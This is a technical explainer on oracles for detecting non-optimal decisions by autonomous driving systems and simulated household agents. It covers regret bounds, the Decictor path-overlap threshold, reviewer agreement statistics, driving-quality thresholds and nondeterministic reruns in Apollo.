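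### Measuring regret

When there is no crash, a tester may want to know how much worse the decision was. Regret is the difference in cost between the chosen action and the best alternative in hindsight:

$$R(a,y) = C(a,y) - \min_b C(b,y)$$

where $a$ is the chosen action, $b$ ranges over all the available actions and $y$ is what the other road users did. No tester can try every alternative, but each attempt gives a lower limit. Suppose a car waits 40 seconds behind a van. If the tester finds a way to pass after 12 seconds with no extra risk, the regret is at least 28 seconds. Trying more alternatives can raise this limit but never lower it.

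The formula assumes that other road users would have acted the same way whatever the car did. The tester therefore misses a fault if an oncoming driver would have slowed to let the car through, and may raise a false alarm if a driver behind would have pulled out at the same time.

Regret can also be high after a good decision that turns out badly. A tester can avoid this problem with Steinmetz and colleagues' gap by averaging the cost over many runs that start at the moment of the decision.

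One of their tests also suggests a practical way to find alternatives. It tries different actions for up to two steps and then hands control back to the policy. In a block-stacking puzzle, this found a better plan in 49.0% of the states that the policy could solve, compared with 20.1% for a separate plan-improvement tool. They had searched for states where the policy did badly, so these are not everyday failure rates.

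On the road, a tester could force the car to start passing the van immediately, then let the ADS finish the manoeuvre. Because the tester changed only one decision, a large improvement would show which decision was at fault.

### Household agents that found a shorter way

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, from December 2025, applies similar comparisons to AI agents that search for objects in simulated homes. Its method, NoD-DGMT, changes a task in a way that should not make it quicker to complete. If the agent completes the changed task in fewer steps, the method reports the original plan as non-optimal.

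| Relation | What the tester changes | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The agent heads for a different object for the first quarter of the original number of steps, then for its real target | 33.6% |
| Action | A different action replaces the one in the middle of the plan, and the agent continues from there | 20.3% |
| Condition | The task becomes stricter; in the experiment, the agent's camera had a narrower view | 36.9% |
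| Scene | Materials or lighting change | 37.0% |

The researchers tested four neural-network planners (DINOv2, SigLIP, SigLIP-Nav and SigLIP-Det) in the AI2-THOR simulator, with 200 original and 200 changed tasks for each relation. The average violation rate was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet but only 113 when given an intermediate goal.

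The researchers inspected the violations and sorted them into four patterns, but they report no independent human check of whether the original decisions were poor. Such a check would matter because the agents were looking for things they couldn't see yet. The 113-step route proves that a shorter one existed, but the agent may have had no reason to try the right room first.

The method also counts a saving of even one step as a violation. If an agent searched equally well both times and the number of steps varied only by chance, it would finish the changed task in fewer steps about half the time, so a violation rate of 37% doesn't by itself show poor planning. Most of the violations probably weren't trivial, because savings of more than 20% were generally more common than smaller ones, but a lucky guess about where to search can also save many steps.

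The action relation carries over best to driving, since it is the same test as forcing the car to pass the van now. The position relation can test route choice. If traffic is the same on both trips and a car reaches the station sooner when it has to go via the library, its usual route wasn't the quickest.

The condition relation works if the tester makes the destination stricter, because parking in one particular bay shouldn't be quicker than parking anywhere on the street. Narrowing the car's view is a poor test, because the car may arrive sooner by failing to see a pedestrian it should have slowed down for. The scene relation suits changes such as the colour of a building. It suits changes in lighting less well, because if the car is faster at night, the tester can't tell whether it was too slow by day or too fast in the dark.

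### Why passing proves so little

Like other partial oracles, these methods can prove that a decision was poor, if their assumptions hold, but not that it was good. A poor decision may pass because the tester didn't find the better alternative. A car that waits two minutes behind every van will pass an easier-state test as long as it never waits longer when the tester removes something from the scene. Even if every setting of a planner leads to a crash, a different planner might have avoided it.

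Steinmetz and colleagues proved a related result about estimates. Suppose a tester knows from the distance and the speed limit that a trip must take at least 30 seconds. This doesn't show that a 40-second trip was poor, because traffic may have made 30 seconds impossible. The tester has to show that a trip of less than 40 seconds was possible. Comparing the trip with another one doesn't help if the tester has only estimated minimum times for both.

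A lower limit on trip time can occasionally show that no faster legal trip was possible, as when the limit is 30 seconds and the trip takes exactly 30. But the fastest trip may not be the best one, and nobody has a comparable limit for delay and collision risk combined in ordinary traffic. A tester who finds a safe way to pass the van after 12 seconds has therefore shown that waiting 40 was too long, but not that 12 was the right time to wait.

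## Thresholds and false alarms

Finding a better alternative to a single decision takes work, so a tool that runs hundreds of tests needs a quick rule for which drives to report. Even a good driver won't repeat a trip to the centimetre, so a rule that reports small differences leaves testers to sort through false alarms. But if the rule ignores larger differences, the test misses faults.

### How Decictor compares two paths

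Cheng and colleagues divide the map into square cells 2 metres wide. Let $A$ be the set of cells that contain the car's recorded positions in the seed scenario, and $B$ the set for the mutated scenario. Decictor treats the two paths as the same decision if

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} > 0.6$$

The overlap between two paths is the number of cells that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers. Two paths count as the same decision if their overlap is above the consistency threshold of 0.6.

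The rule is stricter than "60% the same" suggests. If each path covers $n$ cells and they share $k$, together they cover $2n - k$, so

$$\frac{k}{2n-k} > 0.6 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k > 0.75\,n$$

Two such paths must therefore share more than 75% of their cells to avoid a report. If each path has 100 cells, sharing 76 gives an overlap of 0.61 and no report, while sharing 74 gives 0.59 and a report.

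Cheng and colleagues set the threshold "empirically" and refer readers to a preliminary study on their project website. They say they chose it, along with the time step for placing new vehicles, to reduce the number of scenarios that people would judge differently. All the experiments in the draft use a threshold of 0.6, so they don't show how the results would change at 0.5 or 0.7.

Other researchers could find out, because Cheng and colleagues published their code in January 2025. They would need to repeat the search as well as rescore the old drives, because the threshold also affects which scenarios Decictor mutates.

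### Where the cells mislead

Suppose a straight road runs parallel to the grid, and the car drives 10 centimetres to the left of a line between two rows of cells. In the mutated scenario, it drives 0.3 metres further right, which puts it in the next row for the whole trip. The paths then share no cells, so Decictor reports a non-optimal decision. If the car started elsewhere in a row, it could move up to 1.9 metres sideways without crossing a line, and the overlap would be 1.

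If the car's position within the row is random, a lasting shift of 0.3 metres has a 0.3/2, or 15%, chance of crossing a grid line. The road's direction also matters, because on a long road at a slight angle to the grid, both paths cross the lines repeatedly and the same shift puts them in different rows for only about 15% of the way. The overlap is then roughly 0.85/1.15, or 0.74, which raises no alarm.

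The length of the trip also affects the result. Suppose the seed path is a straight line of length $D$, and in the mutated scenario the car spends a distance $L$ in the next lane for no reason. Ignoring the lane changes themselves, the overlap is

$$\frac{D-L}{D+L}$$

which is above 0.6 only if $L$ is less than a quarter of $D$. A needless detour of 60 metres therefore raises an alarm on a 200-metre trip but not on a 300-metre one.

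Decictor also doesn't measure how often or in what order the car visits cells. If the seed path covers 100 cells and the car drives all of it plus a needless loop that adds 60 more, the overlap is 100/160, or 0.625, and the test still passes even though the car has driven about 120 metres too far. Waiting time doesn't count either, so a car that stops for two minutes on an empty road before continuing along the seed path scores 1.

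Measuring the difference in metres would avoid some of these problems. For example, a tester could add up the lengths of the parts of the new path that lie more than half a lane from the old one. A shift of 0.3 metres would then count as zero, and a 60-metre detour would count as about 60 metres however long the trip was.

Decictor already calculates the distance between paths, but uses it only to guide its search. When the researchers guided the search by cell overlap instead, Decictor made 18.4 reports in the draft's experiment, slightly fewer than when they chose scenarios at random.

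Similar problems occur in tests of perception. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, describes tests that compare the objects a car detects with a reference list of the objects actually present. Common rules accept a match if the centres of the two outlines are within 2 metres, or if their overlap is at least 0.5.

Suppose the car's sensors detect only the rear 3 metres of a 12-metre lorry. The centres of the detected part and the whole lorry are 4.5 metres apart and their overlap is 0.25, so under either rule this counts as both a missed lorry and a false detection. But the rear is the part that matters to a car driving behind the lorry. Looser limits would fix this case, but they could match a detection to the wrong object. Hoss recommends that testers document such choices, especially when the results will help decide whether a vehicle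 can go on public roads.

### What the reviewers confirmed

The six researchers independently judged Decictor's reports, and a report counted as confirmed only if all six called the decision non-optimal. In the final experiment, they confirmed an average of 38.7 out of 63.9 reports, or 61%. The share ranged from 9.0 out of 9.0 for one seed to 1.1 out of 5.8 for another.

The other 39% are not necessarily false alarms. Cheng and colleagues note that an unconfirmed report means only that at least one reviewer was uncertain. If six independent reviewers each recognise 90% of real faults, all six will agree on only

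$$0.9^6 = 53\%$$

of them. A less demanding rule would confirm many more. The following table assumes that each reviewer also wrongly objects to 20% of acceptable decisions.

| Votes needed out of six | Real faults confirmed | Acceptable decisions wrongly confirmed as faults |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 0.006% |
| 5 or more | 89% | 0.2% |
| 4 or more | 98% | 1.7% |

On these assumptions, requiring four votes would be much better than requiring all six. The actual reviewers were probably less independent than assumed, because they had developed the method together and were likely to share views about what counts as a poor decision. The results also suggest this, since even if every report had been a real fault, six independent reviewers would each have had to recognise 92% of the faults to confirm 61% of them unanimously.

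Unanimity protects against one reviewer's odd opinion but not against a mistake that all six share. For example, they may all have judged a detour knowing that the old path stayed clear. Publishing the number of votes for each report would help readers, since a report accepted by five reviewers is much stronger than a report accepted by only one.

#### Comparing the share with other methods

Reviewers confirmed 61% of Decictor's reports, compared with 59% of those from random generation with Decictor's constraint on where new vehicles may go and 57% without it. These similar shares don't show that the constraint fails to prevent false alarms. According to the draft, the researchers had already filtered out the scenarios the constraint is meant to prevent, in which the original path is no longer possible.

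In the draft's smaller experiment, the gap for random generation was wider, with reviewers accepting 44% of reports without the constraint and 63% with it. Part of that gap came from the mix of seeds. Reviewers accepted every report from the lane-following seed, which supplied 4% of the reports without the constraint and 22% of those with it. Excluding that seed lowers the acceptance shares to 42% and 52%.

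The same adjustment helps to show whether Decictor's search produces more borderline cases than random generation. With the lane-following seed excluded, reviewers confirmed 52% of Decictor's reports in the draft, the same share as for random generation with the constraint. The search produced more than twice as many reports without lowering the share confirmed, although results for individual seeds were uneven.

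### How many reports could come from invalid scenarios

In the final experiment, 2.1% of Decictor's scenarios were invalid. Most scenarios lead to no report, so even this small share could matter.

At the draft's average of 77.58 seconds per test, six four-hour runs allow about 1,114 tests. If 2.1% were invalid, that is about 23 scenarios. If the researchers had not filtered them out and each had led to a report, these scenarios would account for 37% of the 63.9 reports and nearly all of the 25.2 that the reviewers did not confirm.

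The true number is probably much smaller. In one of the draft's experiments, Decictor ran its usual search without the constraint, and about 29% of its scenarios were invalid. If it ran at its usual speed, four seeds would have produced roughly 217 invalid scenarios, yet it made only 14.5 reports. Even if all the reports came from invalid scenarios, fewer than 7% of those scenarios led to one. At that rate, 23 invalid scenarios would produce fewer than two reports. Either the filter removed the rest, or cars whose path was blocked usually failed to finish, and Decictor doesn't report unfinished runs.

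Most of the unconfirmed reports therefore need another explanation. For example, the gap may have been narrow enough to make a detour reasonable, or a reviewer may have doubted a real fault.

The same kind of calculation shows why a tool can be reliable for one system but not another. Suppose a car decides poorly in 4% of tests, and the tool reports 90% of those decisions and raises false alarms in 2% of the remaining tests. In 1,000 tests, it makes 36 correct reports and about 19 false ones, so 65% of its reports are correct. Developers then fix most of the faults, and the car decides poorly in only 0.5% of tests. The tool now makes 4.5 correct reports and about 20 false ones, so only 18% are correct, although its threshold and false alarm rate have not changed.

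This may partly explain why the confirmed share varied so much between seeds. But the rate of disputed reports must also differ between situations, because the seed with 9.0 confirmed reports had no unconfirmed ones, while the seed with 1.1 confirmed reports had 4.7. A tester should therefore measure that rate separately for each type of manoeuvre, since an average over six seeds is a poor predictor of the rate for a seventh.

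### Setting thresholds from good driving

Another approach is to measure a system that drives well and report anything outside its normal range. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, from 2021, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers. They kept 26, such as speed, braking and distance from the centre of the lane, that they could apply in a simulator with only one car. This excluded lane changes and distances to other vehicles, so the oracle can't judge what to do at a parked van.

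In a test of whether the measures reflect what people mean by good driving, 63 people rated short video clips from three tracks. Of the 26 measures, 25 correlated with the ratings on at least one track. Average distance from the centre of the lane had the strongest correlation overall, at −0.64, which means people tended to give lower ratings to cars that strayed further.

Some other correlations changed sign between tracks. Faster steering movements correlated with better ratings on one track (0.60) and worse ratings on another (−0.31), so a fixed limit on steering speed that suits one road could be wrong for another.

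To turn the measures into an oracle, Jahangirova and colleagues ran a neural network called DAVE-2 that drove well. For each measure $m_i$ that rises as driving gets worse, they set the threshold at the highest value that DAVE-2 reached on any stretch of road $x$:

$$t_i = \max_x\, m_i(x)$$

If the car never strayed more than 0.5 metres from the centre, for example, the threshold would be 0.5 metres. The oracle raises an alarm if any measure exceeds its threshold. DAVE-2's own drive never exceeds these thresholds, so it causes no false alarms. The researchers also tried allowing false alarms on up to 11% of DAVE-2's stretches, which let them tighten some thresholds. They used a constraint solver to find the best combination.

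They then tested the thresholds on a second network, Chauffeur, and on 33 deliberately damaged versions of it. None of the damaged versions crashed or crossed a line, so a simple safety check would have passed them all. These are some of the results:

| Measures used | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on undamaged Chauffeur | Damaged versions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
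| 2 | 11% | 7% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 73% |

With four to seven measures, thresholds that caused no false alarms on DAVE-2 caused them on 25% to 39% of the stretches that undamaged Chauffeur drove. This is probably because the method sets every threshold as low as DAVE-2's driving allows, even for measures that add little, so a network with a different but harmless style will exceed some of them. When the researchers allowed a few false alarms on DAVE-2, the solver could leave unhelpful thresholds loose, which may be why the last row did better on Chauffeur.

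The 100% detection rates are less impressive than they look. A damaged version counted as caught if it set off an alarm on at least one stretch of road. In every test with a 100% detection rate, undamaged Chauffeur set off alarms on at least two of its 28 stretches, so it would have counted as caught by the same rule.

The best combination without false alarms on Chauffeur detected 24 of the 33 damaged versions, or 73%. Jahangirova and colleagues found it by comparing many combinations on the same test data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a third network. The result is still useful because a collision check would have detected none of the 33.

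Measures taken on an empty track also can't account for the effect of obstacles on people's ratings, which Birchler and colleagues later found.

### Drives that don't repeat

Sometimes two drives differ for reasons unrelated to what the tester changed. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated 6,158 simulated scenarios with Apollo. In 187 of them, about 3%, collisions occurred in some runs but not others.

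In one scenario, Apollo had to get around a stationary vehicle near a traffic light. In 4 of 20 runs, it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit a vehicle waiting at the light. In the other 16, it stopped safely behind that vehicle.

Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but its plans vary between runs because the other modules send it messages at slightly different moments. For example, an update on another car's position may arrive just before the planner makes a plan in one run and just after in another.

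Huai and colleagues counted only changes in collisions. Paths may vary more often, since a car can choose another lane without hitting anything. If Apollo took a markedly different path in 1% of reruns of an unchanged scenario, Decictor's 1,114 tests would include about 11 such runs, equal to a sixth of its reports. Cheng and colleagues' ten repeats of the experiment make the average number of reports more reliable but don't remove false alarms from it.

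Rerunning the reported scenarios would help more. Ten reruns of 64 scenarios would take about 14 hours, compared with 24 hours for the original tests. The tester should also rerun the seeds. If the car takes a detour in 4 of 20 runs with an added vehicle and in 4 of 20 without it, the vehicle probably isn't the cause. The detour may still be a poor decision, because a car that goes the wrong way on one trip in five has a fault even if nobody can trigger it reliably.

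Variation between runs also makes faults easy to miss. The collision in the left-turn scenario has an 80% chance of not appearing in a single run, and a 33% chance of not appearing in any of five runs.

DeFT deals with part of this problem by recording the messages between Apollo's modules. It reconstructs what the planner received at each moment and runs the planner alone on the same input. Huai and colleagues used this method to reliably reproduce the faulty plans behind 658 collisions. A tester could use it to study a needless detour without waiting for it to happen again, but would still need full simulations to find out how often it occurs.

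#### A threshold based on reruns

Reruns of the seed could also supply the consistency threshold. Suppose a tester repeats an unchanged seed $n$ times, compares each path with the reference path, and sets the threshold just below the lowest overlap. If the runs vary only by chance, the probability that the next one falls below all the earlier ones is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Fifty reruns would take about an hour per seed and reduce this probability to about 2%, which still allows up to 22 false alarms in 1,114 tests. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 1,100 reruns per seed, so it makes more sense to use a moderate number and rerun whatever the tool reports. This method would also adjust the threshold to the length of the trip and the position of the grid, which a fixed threshold of 0.6 does not do.

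#### Repeatable but inconsistent

An autopilot that behaves the same way in every rerun can still behave differently when it is restarted partway through a manoeuvre. When Li and colleagues restarted their eight autopilots this way, seven did not brake consistently with the original run, and none accelerated consistently with it.

A driving system can behave differently when a test starts it partway through a manoeuvre than when it reaches that point by driving. Apollo, for example, needs 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when a test starts at that speed than when it has braked from 30. CARLA's built-in autopilot crossed a junction safely ahead of an approaching car. When Li and colleagues restarted it 2.7 metres further along, with both cars at the positions and speeds they had reached in the safe run, it accelerated less and crashed.

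This inconsistency affects any test that restarts a drive at the moment of decision to try an alternative. The car may behave differently after the restart even without the alternative, and the tester may wrongly attribute the change to the alternative. A control run, in which the car restarts and repeats its original choice, gives a fairer comparison. If the control doesn't match the original drive, the tester should compare the alternative with the control.

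Li and colleagues also note that some autopilots pass a test but fail it after the vehicles are rotated on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. An alarm from such a test is probably not false. The inconsistency itself is the fault, because a good driver's decision shouldn't depend on whether the road runs north or east.

### What fewer alarms cost

A tester who gets too many false alarms can require a larger difference before the tool reports a fault. In Decictor, this means lowering the consistency threshold. The tool would then miss some needless detours, and the earlier formula can be used to calculate which ones it would miss on a 200-metre trip.

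| Consistency threshold | Share of cells that equally long lists must have in common | Detours that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 89% | Under 22 metres |
| 0.6 | More than 75% | Under 50 metres |
| 0.4 | More than 57% | Under 86 metres |

At 0.4, a car could spend 80 metres of the trip in the wrong lane without a report.

The share of confirmed reports can rise despite this loss. Suppose that lowering the threshold removed 20 of the 25 unconfirmed reports and 10 of the 39 confirmed ones. The confirmed share would rise from 61% to 85%, but the tester would lose about a quarter of the confirmed reports. The loss would matter less if the flaws behind those ten also caused some of the remaining 29, and most if one of the ten was the only sign of a separate flaw.

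For developers, the extra alarms are usually worth having. If a reviewer needs five minutes per report, the 30 reports in this example take two and a half hours, which is short compared with 24 hours of simulation. A regulator has more reason to avoid false alarms, because a wrong report could delay approval of a vehicle that drives well. But the regulator could keep the threshold at 0.6 and get the same protection by requiring reruns and human review before a report counts against the manufacturer.

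Choosing the best threshold requires knowing how many faults Decictor misses. The confirmed share does not measure this, because the reviewers judged only drives that Decictor had reported. They would also need to judge a random sample of the roughly 1,050 drives it did not report. If they found 2 poor decisions in a sample of 100, the best estimate would be 21 missed faults in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 74. They would need to judge a few hundred more drives to tell whether Decictor misses fewer faults than it finds.
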